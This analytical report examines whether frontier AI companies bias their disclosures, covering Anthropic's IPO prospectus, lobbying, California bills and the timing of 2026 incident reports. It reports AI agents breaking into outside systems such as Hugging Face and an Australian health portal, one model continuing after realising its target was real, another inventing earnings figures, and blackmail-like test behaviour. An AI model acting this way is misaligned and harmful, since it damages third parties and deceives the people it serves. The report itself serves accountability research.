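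Elsewhere, the S-1 covers subjects that Anthropic's model reports have neglected. The company told investors that the effects of regular use on "mental health, cognitive development, and social behavior" were not yet fully understood, as quoted in The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*, and that minors might be especially vulnerable to harmful content. It also mentioned public controversy over the land, water and electricity that data centres use, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Reuel and colleagues had given Anthropic zero for its reporting on environmental impact.

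These passages describe how public concern could hurt Anthropic but not how much water it uses, so they do not fill the gap. A company can warn that an effect is poorly understood without having studied it, and fear of lawsuits may even encourage this.

The S-1 revealed much more about Anthropic's resources. The company had declined to give the Foundation Model Transparency Index a good deal of information, calling it proprietary. Yet the prospectus named suppliers and amounts, including at least $110 billion promised to Amazon and up to $120.5 billion to SpaceX's AI business, according to Hindustan Times. Anthropic was no less commercial in October, but investors needed the figures to value its shares, and the law required the company to provide them.

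### Whether Anthropic exaggerated or minimized the danger

Many reporters thought Anthropic had been remarkably frank. Mills called the filing "unusually candid" and said no other company in modern history had gone to such extremes. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) notes that the risk factors also include the company's relations with the Pentagon and Amodei's reputation.

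Mowshowitz came to almost the opposite conclusion. He thought Anthropic had discussed existential risk too briefly, treated most problems with controlling AI as routine, and played down its own willingness to pay for safety. He also complained that it mentioned existential risk only in the passive voice. A phrase quoted by IBTimes UK fits this complaint, since Anthropic attributes concern about catastrophe to people "both within our organization" and outside it, when it could have told investors what its own leaders believe.

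Some of Anthropic's staff have been much more direct. Wang and Soni report that Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher there, put the chance that AI could kill humans within the next decade at more than 10%. An investor might reasonably consider that estimate important, but it is one employee's judgment. A company that put a probability of extinction in a prospectus would have to defend it to its auditors, underwriters and perhaps a court.

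Mills and Mowshowitz can both be right, because Mills compares the S-1 with other companies' prospectuses, which rarely mention extinction, while Mowshowitz compares it with what Anthropic says elsewhere. Only the second comparison bears directly on disclosure bias, because it compares what Anthropic published with what it believes. The S-1 is softer than Anthropic's other statements about the likelihood of catastrophe, but harsher about the limits of Anthropic's safety tests.

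Later events partly support Mowshowitz's point about costs. He understood the S-1 to mean that Anthropic would bring in outside evaluators on its own but slow down only if the whole industry did. About five weeks later, Amodei announced the training delay. If Anthropic already expected to do this, it had told investors less about its willingness to slow down than it soon told the public. But Anthropic did warn investors of a delay in the S-1, so they had the fact that mattered most to the value of their shares.

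Wang and Soni found that the September draft also gave no figure for spending on safety research. Anthropic called the work "resource-intensive" and said that the returns were uncertain. That same month, it had said publicly that safety work took about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in a sample week in July. Accounting rules require companies to report total spending on research and development, but not to list safety separately. Anthropic may have thought one week too short a sample for a prospectus. It may also have recognized that some investors might find 6% wasteful and many critics would find it far too low.

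Anthropic's founders also told prospective shareholders that anything as powerful as AI can be used "for ill as well as good" and that they had started the company largely to help avoid the dangers, according to Boston 25 News. The prospectus described bringing forth "an age of miracles". This fits the view that companies talk about AI's dangers to advertise its power, but it would be hard to write an honest letter about a company founded to make AI safe without saying that AI is dangerous.

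The warnings did not deter buyers. During the roadshow, Anthropic increased the offering from 825 million shares to 980 million and raised the price above its original range. The day before trading began, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety led a public statement about the company's risk-taking that now has more than 1,000 signatories, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*. Investors may have doubted the worst warnings, judged the profits worth the risk, or reasoned that their shares' performance would not matter if a catastrophe destroyed humanity.

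### Why page counts do not measure candour

The length of Anthropic's risk section attracted a lot of attention. The counts look very different from one another:

| Filing | Length of the risk factors | Share of the document |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September draft | about 80 pages | 31% of a 261-page main body |
| Anthropic, October S-1 | 93 pages | 28% of 335 pages |
| SpaceX | about 38 pages | 14% of a 277-page main body |

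Anthropic's section grew by about 13 pages between the draft and the public filing. Its share of the document seemed to shrink because Reuters counted only the main body of the draft, while the later count covered the whole filing. Someone could therefore cite the page counts to argue that Anthropic was more candid in October, or the percentages to argue that it was less so.

Word counts are better than page counts, but neither reliably measures how dangerous a company's technology is. Mills gives 69,800 words for Anthropic's risk factors, 15,600 for Meta's when it went public and 50,400 for those of Quantinuum, which builds quantum computers. Quantinuum's total is more than three times Meta's, but few people think a quantum computer is more than three times as dangerous as a social network. Lawyers' habits, the year of the filing and the complexity of the business all affect the length.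 Repetition also adds words, and Mowshowitz says Anthropic's document often repeats itself.

Specific wording is probably a better sign of candour. Hope, Hu and Lu (2016), in *The Benefits of Specific Risk-Factor Disclosures*, measured how often companies' risk factors mentioned specifics such as named places, organizations, dates and amounts. Markets reacted more strongly to filings with more specific risk factors, which suggests that investors learned more from them. By this standard, Anthropic's statement that four models broke into outside systems is more informative than several pages on what AI might do in the future.

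A more useful comparison would check a company's S-1 against a list of problems the company demonstrably knew about when it filed. Researchers could record whether the S-1 mentions each problem, whether it describes the problem as real or hypothetical, and whether it gives any numbers. This would still miss problems that neither leaked nor appeared in a system card.

### Other AI companies that sold shares

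SpaceX's section is shorter than Anthropic's, and the gap in AI coverage is probably larger than the page totals suggest, because SpaceX's 38 pages also cover rockets and satellites. This gap doesn't necessarily mean Anthropic was more forthcoming. The law requires companies to disclose what could hurt the whole company, and AI is a smaller part of SpaceX's business, so a danger from its Grok models could fill fewer pages even if both companies were equally honest.

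Going public in Hong Kong in January 2026 led two Chinese developers, Zhipu and MiniMax, to disclose unflattering financial and legal facts. Zhipu reported in its prospectus that it had lost almost 3 billion yuan in 2024 on revenue of 312 million yuan. It also warned that it was on a US government list that restricts its access to American technology. MiniMax told investors that Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. Discovery were suing it for copyright infringement. Each company raised around $600 million, less than 1% of what Anthropic raised, and both answer to different regulators than Anthropic does, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of fundraising on how they discuss catastrophic risk.

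OpenAI gave private investors a risk section in March 2026, although the law did not require disclosures as detailed as those in an S-1. A company selling private shares has good reason to volunteer warnings, because a buyer who was clearly warned of a risk will struggle to claim that the company concealed it. OpenAI's risk section is further evidence that fundraising can lead companies to disclose risks, though mainly to investors.

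### OpenAI's postponed listing

If preparing an S-1 forces companies to reveal bad news, those with a lot of it have a reason to stay private. OpenAI's decision to put off its IPO could be an example. A public filing would have required audited accounts and a careful description of its agents' attack on Hugging Face, while the company kept discovering new incidents.

There are at least two other explanations. Altman suggested the first, that OpenAI should not go public while it was dealing with serious safety problems. Its pauses in training support this explanation, since they show that the company was willing to delay other things that autumn. Quarterly pressure from shareholders could have made such pauses harder.

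The other explanation is that OpenAI's finances were weak. Its adjusted operating loss in the third quarter was larger than its revenue. By November it was seeking $30 billion in what Reuters expected to be its last private round before an IPO, according to *Anthropic eyes $1.4 trillion IPO valuation*, and it raised half that amount. The shortfall came too late to have caused a decision made in September, but the same weak finances may explain both. A bad market is a less convincing reason, because Anthropic sold more shares than planned at a higher price in the same month, despite a sell-off in technology stocks.

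Anthropic's listing also counts somewhat against the idea that incidents alone kept OpenAI private, because Anthropic had security incidents too and reported them. But OpenAI's incidents were more serious and were still unfolding. If a company signs a prospectus while it is still finding out what its models have done, its statements could prove false within weeks.

OpenAI could have either a cynical or a responsible reason for avoiding the strict liability of an S-1. If it lists in 2027, it will have to publish its nonpublic drafts. If OpenAI played down the incidents in a draft from before September, that would support the suspicion that it wanted to avoid disclosure, while a full description would suggest another cause for the delay.

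The delay also distorts the evidence available to outsiders. If companies with the worst news stay private, the published S-1s will come from companies with less to hide, and the average filing will make the industry look more open than it is.

### What so few listings can show

Frontier AI has had too few offerings to apply the methods of Lang and Lundholm. Suppose that SpaceX, Anthropic, Zhipu and MiniMax had all published a higher proportion of good news before they listed. If each company were equally likely to shift toward good or bad news by chance, all four would shift in the same direction one time in eight. Even a shift by all four would therefore be weak evidence, and weaker still because the companies differ in size, country and business.

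Even as a single case, Anthropic's listing is hard to reconcile with the claim that a company about to sell shares will always hide risks. Anthropic told investors about break-ins, blackmail and possible extinction while asking them for tens of billions of dollars. It may still have chosen its wording to reassure them. In the listing, Anthropic disclosed far more about money and legal exposure than in its voluntary reports, but less about how particular models behaved in tests.

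The SEC's correspondence could help explain why. The agency can publish its letters to a company, and the company's replies, from 20 business days after a registration takes effect, which for Anthropic means mid-December 2026. Outsiders could then compare the letters with the successive drafts to see whether Anthropic volunteered the statement that its own models had behaved like blackmailers, by including it in the June draft, or added it because SEC staff asked. If staff asked for it, the regulator would deserve some of the credit for the candour that impressed reporters.

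## Whether companies tell lawmakers what they tell the public

The SEC can publish its correspondence with a company, but nobody publishes a similar record of what companies tell Congress. Congress is exempt from the Freedom of Information Act, and lobbying reports contain little more than a sum of money and a list of subjects. The best evidence of what AI companies tell politicians comes from European officials' records and from letters about bills in California.

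Disclosure bias would require a company to give lawmakers a different account of the facts than it gives the public, for example by describing a safeguard without mentioning how easily users get around it. A company that praises regulation in speeches and then asks lawmakers for weaker rules may be inconsistent, but that alone is not disclosure bias.

### Money for lobbyists and for elections

Anthropic spent $2.11 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026 and OpenAI spent $1.53 million, according to filings reported in Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). Each amount was the company's highest quarterly total yet. In the first half of the year, Anthropic spent $3.53 million and OpenAI $2.22 million, according to PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026).

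Google regularly spends more than $3 million a quarter on lobbying, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent record sums on lobbying in the US*. Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023) reports that Meta spent $5.1 million in the third quarter of 2023. Meta spent about $24 million in all of 2024. Both companies also lobby on issues other than AI, such as privacy and children's safety. xAI is hard to compare because its parent, SpaceX, also lobbies about rockets and satellites.

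These sums are small for the companies: at its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in $2.11 million of revenue in about 16 minutes. OpenAI reported in its filing that it discussed cybersecurity tests of frontier models, safety oversight, copyright, and antitrust protection for companies that share information. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) points out that listing a subject does not show whether a company supports or opposes a particular provision.

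Much more money has gone to political groups. AI developers, executives and investors gave over $180 million to industry-affiliated groups before the 2026 midterm elections, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). Most of these groups are super PACs, which may spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. The two main networks of these groups want different laws.

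| | Leading the Future | Public First Action |
|---|---|---|
| Money raised | $125 million | $80 million |
| Largest known donors | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz and their investment firm ($50 million); Greg Brockman and his wife ($25 million) | Anthropic ($40 million) |
| Aims | Light regulation, and one national law that overrides state laws | More government oversight, and no federal override of state laws |

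The totals come from Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*, and the amounts given by Leading the Future's donors come from Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026). Amodei also gave $1 million of his own money to a super PAC that favours safeguards, according to Baeza Garcia's *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* (2026). Meta has two super PACs of its own, according to Lau, Tolentino and Lennett's *November 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2025).

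The biggest fight between Leading the Future and Public First was partly about disclosure. Alex Bores, a candidate for Congress, had co-written New York's RAISE Act, which requires frontier developers to publish safety protocols and disclose safety incidents. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him in the June primary and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost to another candidate who had campaigned on AI safety.

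Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) cites an analysis by The Intercept, which found that the Leading the Future network had routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog's complaint alleges that this broke federal election disclosure rules. Leading the Future did not respond to The Intercept.

### Why lobbying could push disclosure either way

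A company that opposes a rule benefits if lawmakers think its models are already fairly safe, so it may tell them about its safeguards and leave out the tests those safeguards failed.

A company that wants Congress to override state laws may gain from stressing danger, because threats to national security are usually a federal matter. A company that wants rules its rivals can't afford to follow may also gain from stressing danger, and Sacks accused Anthropic of seeking such rules.

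Companies have more reason to emphasize capabilities when AI policy is framed as a race with China. Lau and colleagues report that Leading the Future argued that state laws like the RAISE Act would "open the door for China to win the global race for AI leadership". This argument works best if lawmakers believe that American models are powerful and improving quickly, so companies have little reason to mention that a model is unreliable. A dangerous-capability result can help the argument, though, because lawmakers would not want China to have such a model first.

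Lawmakers would like to know when they can believe a lobbyist. In *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (1989), the economists Joseph Farrell and Robert Gibbons showed that two audiences can sometimes believe a public statement that neither would believe in private, even when the statement cannot be checked and the speaker faces no direct penalty for lying.

Suppose a company announces that its model is dangerously powerful, and the rules that follow cost it $15 billion. Customers will pay it an extra $20 billion if the claim is true, but only $5 billion if it is false, because they soon find out. Making the claim publicly therefore gains a company $5 billion if its model is powerful and loses it $10 billion if its model is ordinary, so only companies with powerful models will make the claim, and everyone can believe it. If companies spoke to each audience privately, they would all tell customers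 that their models were powerful and regulators that they were ordinary, so neither audience would learn anything.

This works only if lawmakers ignore private reassurances. If they believe a lobbyist who says the public warnings were overdone, the company with an ordinary model escapes the rules and keeps the $5 billion. A gap between what companies say in public and in private would therefore make their public warnings less credible.

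### What policy experts have seen

For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024 about how companies influence American policy. The experts came from government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups, and none then worked for a company developing general-purpose AI. They named agenda-setting (steering which problems lawmakers discuss) in 15 interviews and ordinary advocacy in 13.

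"Information management" came up in nine interviews. It means that companies use their knowledge advantage over governments to shape what officials learn, usually by withholding information. The experts' examples included OpenAI publishing less about GPT-4 than about earlier models, companies' silence about their training data, and companies' claims that they did not know about working conditions at their data suppliers. One expert said AI developers could also slow down or stonewall official inquiries.

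The same expert said industry was also "selectively sharing examples of proactive, responsible use", partly to suggest that regulation was less necessary. This would be a bias towards good news about safety rather than towards capabilities. It resembles OpenAI's prominent claim that Astra was the most aligned model in the world.

These interviews are better evidence that information management happens than of how common it is. The researchers showed interviewees a table of ways to influence policy, which probably prompted some to mention methods they would not have thought of on their own. Most of the examples also concern information that companies kept from everyone, so they do not show that companies told lawmakers something different from what they told the public.

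The experts' views do not fit the accusation that companies use fear to obtain strict rules. Most worried that industry influence would produce weak rules or none, and only three discussed companies using policy against competitors. One of these three thought AI companies weren't trying to do this yet because they had not successfully commercialized their products, which they have since done. Most of the experts did not think that companies had already captured American AI policy.

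Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) are more alarmed in a later study, *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*. They searched news articles about major AI events and identified 27 patterns of corporate capture, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*. News coverage can show that companies use many methods, but journalists are more likely to report on suspicious meetings than routine ones.

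### OpenAI and the European AI Act

The best-documented private lobbying took place in Europe. For *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, Perrigo (2023) used freedom of information requests to obtain records of OpenAI's contacts with the European Commission, which had proposed the AI Act.

Three OpenAI employees met Commission officials in June 2022. The official record says they were worried that the law would treat general-purpose systems as "high risk", which would bring strict duties of transparency and human oversight. In September OpenAI sent officials a seven-page white paper. It argued that GPT-3, the model that preceded ChatGPT, was not high-risk in itself, though people could use it in high-risk ways. OpenAI called its safety approach "industry-leading" and asked officials to:

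- drop an amendment that would have classed systems as high-risk if they generated text or images that people could mistake for human work;
- exempt some uses in education and employment, such as drafting job descriptions;
- let developers update a model quickly for safety reasons without a lengthy new assessment.

The European Parliament's version of the law, approved in June 2023, left out the amendment and put lighter duties on powerful general models than the high-risk category would have. A policy analyst at the campaign group Access Now told Perrigo that a new exemption was also very much what OpenAI wanted. In May, Altman had told the US Senate that a government agency should license the most powerful models, and by June he was touring world capitals and calling for global regulation.

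OpenAI explained that policymakers had asked for its views in 2022, and that it had commented on the draft at the time. The dates partly support this. The white paper preceded ChatGPT and Altman's testimony, so OpenAI might have changed its mind. Altman also didn't hide his objections in 2023. He told reporters in London that OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply, though he later withdrew the threat. But an analyst who read the white paper found it hard to reconcile OpenAI's boasts about its safety measures with its reluctance to have them made a legal minimum.

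Most of the white paper is about how to classify products, so it is less relevant to disclosure bias than a meeting on 31 March 2023. According to the Commission's record of that meeting, OpenAI demonstrated ChatGPT's safety features and told officials that developers could adjust instructions to make the AI refuse to explain, for example, how to create dangerous substances. Perrigo objects that researchers had got around such refusals with "jailbreaks", carefully worded prompts that make a model ignore its safety rules.

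OpenAI knew that jailbreaks still worked, because it had said so in its GPT-4 technical report two weeks earlier. In this case OpenAI was more candid in public than in its conversation with officials, as recorded. However, the record is an official's summary, which may have left out a mention of jailbreaks. The officials could also have read the report.

Wei and colleagues write that companies are often less supportive of regulation in private than in public, but they cite this same article, so their statement is not independent confirmation of it.

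### Letters about two California bills

In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to take precautions against catastrophic harm and made them liable in some cases if they didn't. The companies' main letters on the bill soon became public, so this section compares the companies' general statements with what they requested on a specific bill.

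OpenAI had called for regulation but opposed the safety bill. In August 2024 Jason Kwon wrote to the bill's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, that it would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California, and that the federal government should regulate frontier AI because of its importance to national security. This explanation is consistent with what Altman had told the Senate. Wiener replied that he would also prefer a federal law but doubted that Congress would pass one. Kokotajlo and another former OpenAI researcher wrote that Altman had repeatedly called for regulation and then opposed it once it was proposed. OpenAI rejected this description of its position.

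Anthropic talks about catastrophe more than its rivals do, but in July it asked for a weaker bill, arguing that detailed rules were premature while the science of AI safety was so young. It wanted to stop the state from suing companies before any harm had occurred, and to remove a planned new regulator. Legislators made many of the changes, and Amodei then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he was not certain. Newsom vetoed the bill, which Meta and Google had opposed and Musk, who owned xAI, had supported.

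The next bill, SB 53, became California's transparency act. Anthropic endorsed it in September 2025, saying that it would prefer a federal law but that AI would keep advancing in the meantime. Liberal.gr's *Η Anthropic προσπαθεί να φτάσει την OpenAI ενώ συγκρούεται με την κυβέρνηση* reports that Anthropic had also opposed a proposed ten-year federal ban on state AI rules. SB 53 probably required few changes from Anthropic, which already published much of what the law would require. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want the law to codify what they already do, so that competitors have to match it.

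In an open letter in August 2025, OpenAI instead asked Newsom to treat a company as meeting California's requirements if it had signed the European Union's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. It said this would avoid duplicated and conflicting rules. Brundage, who had already left OpenAI, publicly called the letter misleading.

OpenAI's request mattered for public disclosure because companies report mainly to officials under the European code and the federal agreements, whereas SB 53 requires them to publish. A company could have given regulators everything they wanted while telling the public less. But OpenAI made the request openly, and wanting to avoid three sets of paperwork is an ordinary business motive.

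### National rules and SB 813 in 2026

By the autumn of 2026, OpenAI's executives were calling more strongly for federal safety rules. Brockman also signed the voluntary safety agreement between six technology executives and Trump. But Leading the Future, a political group that he and his wife had funded, opposed rules that "unduly constrain or delay AI development" and was spending millions on at least 48 congressional races, Reuters reported. A spokesman for a rival group accused industry leaders of saying they support regulation only because they know it is popular.

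OpenAI said that Brockman and his wife had made the donation in a personal capacity. They later backed out of a pledge to give another $25 million, according to a New York Times report cited by Reuters. Brockman had written in 2025 that being in favour of AI did not mean being against regulation. Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

OpenAI and Leading the Future can both say they want a national framework because the phrase covers very different laws. It could mean mandatory testing before release, or a light federal law that mainly blocks stricter state laws. Comparing slogans therefore reveals little about whether a company is consistent. To judge that, one would need to know which duties the company asked Congress to include.

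Anthropic's public and private positions also appear to conflict. It gave $40 million to Public First Action, which opposes laws that override state rules, and Amodei has called that approach "too blunt". But the company's leaked draft bill would have overridden significant parts of state law. Cimino says Anthropic wanted only a narrow override in exchange for a stronger national standard, which could reconcile the two positions. The public could ask for that explanation only because the draft leaked.

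Both companies also backed California's SB 813. In its 2025 form, the bill would have let the state approve private organizations to certify AI models as safe, and given developers of certified models a defence in some lawsuits over injuries. If the version the companies supported kept that defence, they had reason to want both the outside checks on their safety claims and the prospect of paying less if those claims were wrong. Their support shows that rivals on opposite sides of an election campaign can want the same law, but not whether they gave legislators a full account of their test results.

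### The political price of talking about risk

In its prospectus, Anthropic warned that political hostility to its safety positions could lead to investigations, selective enforcement and worse treatment in government purchasing, and could affect visa decisions for its employees, according to Newsbeast, citing Politico. The company added that its executives' statements had already drawn criticism from influential politicians and regulators.

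Anthropic had already faced some of these consequences. In February 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its models, and the Defense Department designated the company a supply-chain risk. Export restrictions in June led the company to disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic told investors that it might suffer "material revenue losses or business disruptions" from the February events, according to Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

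However, Anthropic's warnings about AI did not clearly cause either episode. The Pentagon acted after the company refused to allow some offensive military uses of its models, and the export restrictions followed concerns about the models' hacking abilities. The company also had political quarrels unrelated to safety. Amodei had called Trump a "feudal warlord" before the 2024 election, and Sacks had objected to the company's hiring of former Biden administration officials, according to TechRepublic's *Anthropic Distances Itself From Trump Administration*. A company that said just as much about risk but had better relations with the White House might have suffered much less.

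The prospectus is still evidence against the idea that warning about danger is simply a profitable lobbying strategy. A company that expects retaliation for its safety positions has a reason to soften them, but less reason to hide a particular test result, because the hostility Anthropic describes is directed at its views and at restrictions on its products.

### Advocacy or biased disclosure

Most of the differences between what the companies told the public and what they told lawmakers in these cases are ordinary advocacy. OpenAI asked European officials to classify its products as less risky and opposed SB 1047 outright, while Anthropic asked for changes to the bill. The companies were open about most of these positions or had plausible explanations for them, and lawmakers know that companies argue for their own interests. The cases do support a narrower complaint, that companies are more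 enthusiastic about regulation in general than about specific bills.

The only apparent factual gap is from the March 2023 meeting, where officials seem to have heard about ChatGPT's refusals but not about jailbreaks. That omission would have made a safeguard look better than it was, which suits a company trying to avoid strict rules. One summary of one meeting can't establish a pattern, but researchers could look for one by requesting the European Commission's records of later meetings with AI companies. They could compare each record with the company's latest system card at the time and note which failures appear only in the card.

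## Whether bad news comes out without compulsion

Incidents usually have dates, so they can show how long a company waited to disclose them. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all acknowledged that their models had reached outside systems without permission, mostly during tests of hacking ability. The companies had obvious commercial reasons to keep quiet. If those reasons delay bad news, there should be long gaps between the day a company learned of an incident and the day the public did.

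### When companies knew and when they spoke

| Incident | When it happened | When the company knew | When the public learned | Gap between the last two | What prompted disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 21 July | 1 day | Hugging Face had already announced the breach |
| Anthropic and three organizations | From April | 24 July | 30 July | 6 days | A review that Anthropic began after OpenAI's disclosure |
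| Meta | | | By mid-September | | |
| Google and three companies | May | Late July | 18 September | About 7 weeks | A Wall Street Journal report |
| OpenAI and Australia's Medicare statistics portal | 18 June | By 12 August | By 24 September | About 6 weeks | The Australian government's announcement |

Meta's row is mostly blank because too little about its case is certain. According to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026), Meta said its model had not escaped a secure test environment or carried out an advanced attack.

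How long a company takes to notice an incident depends on its monitoring, and only the delay after that is a choice about disclosure. Anthropic took about three months to notice the earliest of its three incidents, but then published all three in six days. Its disclosure would look slow rather than quick if the delay were counted from the incident instead of its discovery.

The date of discovery can also be disputed. OpenAI says in its technical report that it first connected its models to the Hugging Face breach on 20 July, but the report also describes earlier warnings. Around 26 May an internal team saw agents reaching the internet when they were not supposed to. On 27 June the staff on call investigated an alert and advised that the test that had caused it could continue. On 5 July responders found that agents had taken control of an internal system, and OpenAI resumed its cyber tests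 two days later.

OpenAI published this history on 26 August, 92 days after the first of those dates. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company had missed some warnings and failed to act on others. OpenAI says this happened because the leaders responsible for incident response did not see how significant the agents' behaviour was. If so, some employees knew about the problem weeks before anyone who could have decided to disclose it did.

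### How likely exposure was

OpenAI announced its role in the Hugging Face breach within a day of discovering it, but it had little chance of keeping it secret. Hugging Face had published its own account on 16 July and reported the attack to the police without knowing who was behind it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. When OpenAI got in touch on 20 July, Hugging Face's investigators had already found the name of an OpenAI server.

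Anthropic's disclosure is harder to explain this way. On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic began searching the records of 141,006 test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that six of those runs had reached the systems of three real organizations. The two organizations that Anthropic managed to contact before publishing had noticed nothing, so it might have been able to keep the incidents quiet. But it had to tell them so that they could repair their systems, and they could then tell others.

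Google handled a similar problem differently. Irregular, an outside firm that tests models for several developers, was involved in both companies' incidents. It told all the affected developers about the problem in late July, according to Financial Express' *How Google Gemini hacked 3 companies during AI safety tests*. Google made sure the three affected companies knew, but it told the public nothing until a newspaper found out. Google confirmed the incident on the Friday after the Wall Street Journal's report, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm, Google confirms*.

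Google's reason for staying silent was that its safety measures had worked, since its model stopped each time it realized that a company was real. That silence is odd if companies simply publish good news and hide bad news. Anthropic had worse news to report, because one of its models, Claude Opus 4.7, recognized that it had reached a real company and carried on. Google may have thought that few readers of a story about its model breaking into companies would notice that the model had stopped.

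OpenAI's longest delay involved Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. An agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal on 18 June (19 June in Australia), and OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August. OpenAI emailed the agency that runs the portal on 10 September, 84 days after the breach and at least 29 days after the company knew. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports that the email went to a public address that staff checked once a day. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the incident before Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026) covered it on 24 September.

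OpenAI was not responsible for the whole delay. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* draws on almost 100 pages of official emails and text messages, which show that the prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after OpenAI's email. On 18 September the agency's head of information security wrote that he would ask OpenAI not to publish anything without mutual agreement. So for at least part of the last two weeks, the Australian government also wanted to keep the breach from the public. That does not excuse the delay in the first four weeks, when only OpenAI knew.

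At a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October, Jason Kwon apologized for OpenAI's handling of the breach. He said the company had learned that it is "better to inform, even with partial information", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

### Incidents that companies decide are not incidents

A company can also keep bad news private by deciding that it does not count as an incident. In early September, Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents had taken over a dormant German wiki in the spring, and that OpenAI officials had known and chosen not to disclose it. OpenAI replied that the episode was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*. The same article says that OpenAI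 acknowledged some other incidents, including an intrusion into RubyGems, a public library of software packages, only after third parties had reported them.

OpenAI and Google each had a defensible reason for staying silent, but each company alone decided what was worth reporting. Outsiders could not object to these decisions because they did not know about them.

On 16 September OpenAI published rules for reporting such behaviour, along with six new cases. It conceded that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal", as quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*. It had often held cases until it could report several together, or put them in a new model's system card. Using system cards delays bad news until a launch, when most readers are paying attention to what the new model can do.

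Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* gives the dates on which OpenAI discovered several of the six cases. OpenAI published one of these 38 days after discovering it, another after 69 days and others after 114 days. These cases were embarrassing but fairly harmless. In one, a model made up earnings figures because it could not find the ones a user wanted.

OpenAI now aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a little investigation within twelve, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. It set no deadline for complex cases, including many that affect other organizations. The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026) reports that the Hugging Face breach would have counted as complex. Tom's Hardware suggests that the Medicare breach did too. That would explain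 why the six reports left it out, although OpenAI had emailed the Australians six days earlier.

The rules set firm targets for the cases that matter least to outsiders and leave the most serious ones to the company's judgment, though OpenAI intends to publish an initial notice of those "as soon as possible". There are good reasons to take longer over complex cases. For example, publishing before the affected organization has fixed its systems could invite another attack.

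OpenAI also warned that the six reports do not show how often its models misbehave. Anthropic's July report was more useful here because it gave the number of runs the company had checked. Six in 141,006 runs is about one in 23,500. Readers can use that rate to judge the risk, though it would be too low if the review missed any cases. ETV Bharat notes that Anthropic later reported a fourth incident, after a researcher resigned over safety.

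### What the delays say about incentives

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares when it published the three incidents, 59 days after submitting its confidential draft S-1 on 1 June. Google, which had no comparable need for investors' money, stayed silent for seven weeks about a similar problem. This is the opposite of what one would expect if fundraising made companies hide bad news.

However, the IPO itself may have encouraged Anthropic to be open. The company would soon have to tell investors about anything that could seriously hurt its business, so keeping quiet in July might have delayed the news by only three months. It was also better for Anthropic to have the story reported in the summer than during the roadshow. A company that expects to disclose something eventually gains little by waiting, unless it can finish raising money first.

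OpenAI's announcement probably mattered more. Once OpenAI admitted that its models had broken out of a test, people had reason to ask whether other developers' models had done the same, which in Dye's model makes silence more suspicious. Anthropic praised OpenAI for publishing and urged other developers to do similar reviews. This is roughly how unraveling should work, with each disclosure making the next more likely. But Google was still able to stay silent until September, which suggests the pressure was limited, perhaps because few outsiders knew which companies used Irregular.

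Disclosure is much less damaging for a company that can present its bad news as milder than a rival's, and disclosing after OpenAI also let Anthropic do this. Anthropic pointed out that its models had used an open internet connection while OpenAI's had broken through a barrier, and that its newest model had stopped when it realized that a target was real. It described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That description may well be right, and Anthropic also said that Claude Mythos 5 had fallen short of ideal behaviour and that three incidents were too few to show a trend.

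These cases don't give a reliable estimate of the usual delay, because the table can include only incidents that came out. Suppose a company learns of ten incidents, publishes four within a week and never mentions the other six. Its average delay would appear to be less than a week even though it had hidden most of the incidents. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* notes that Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI all reported incidents months after they happened, so there could easily be others not yet reported.

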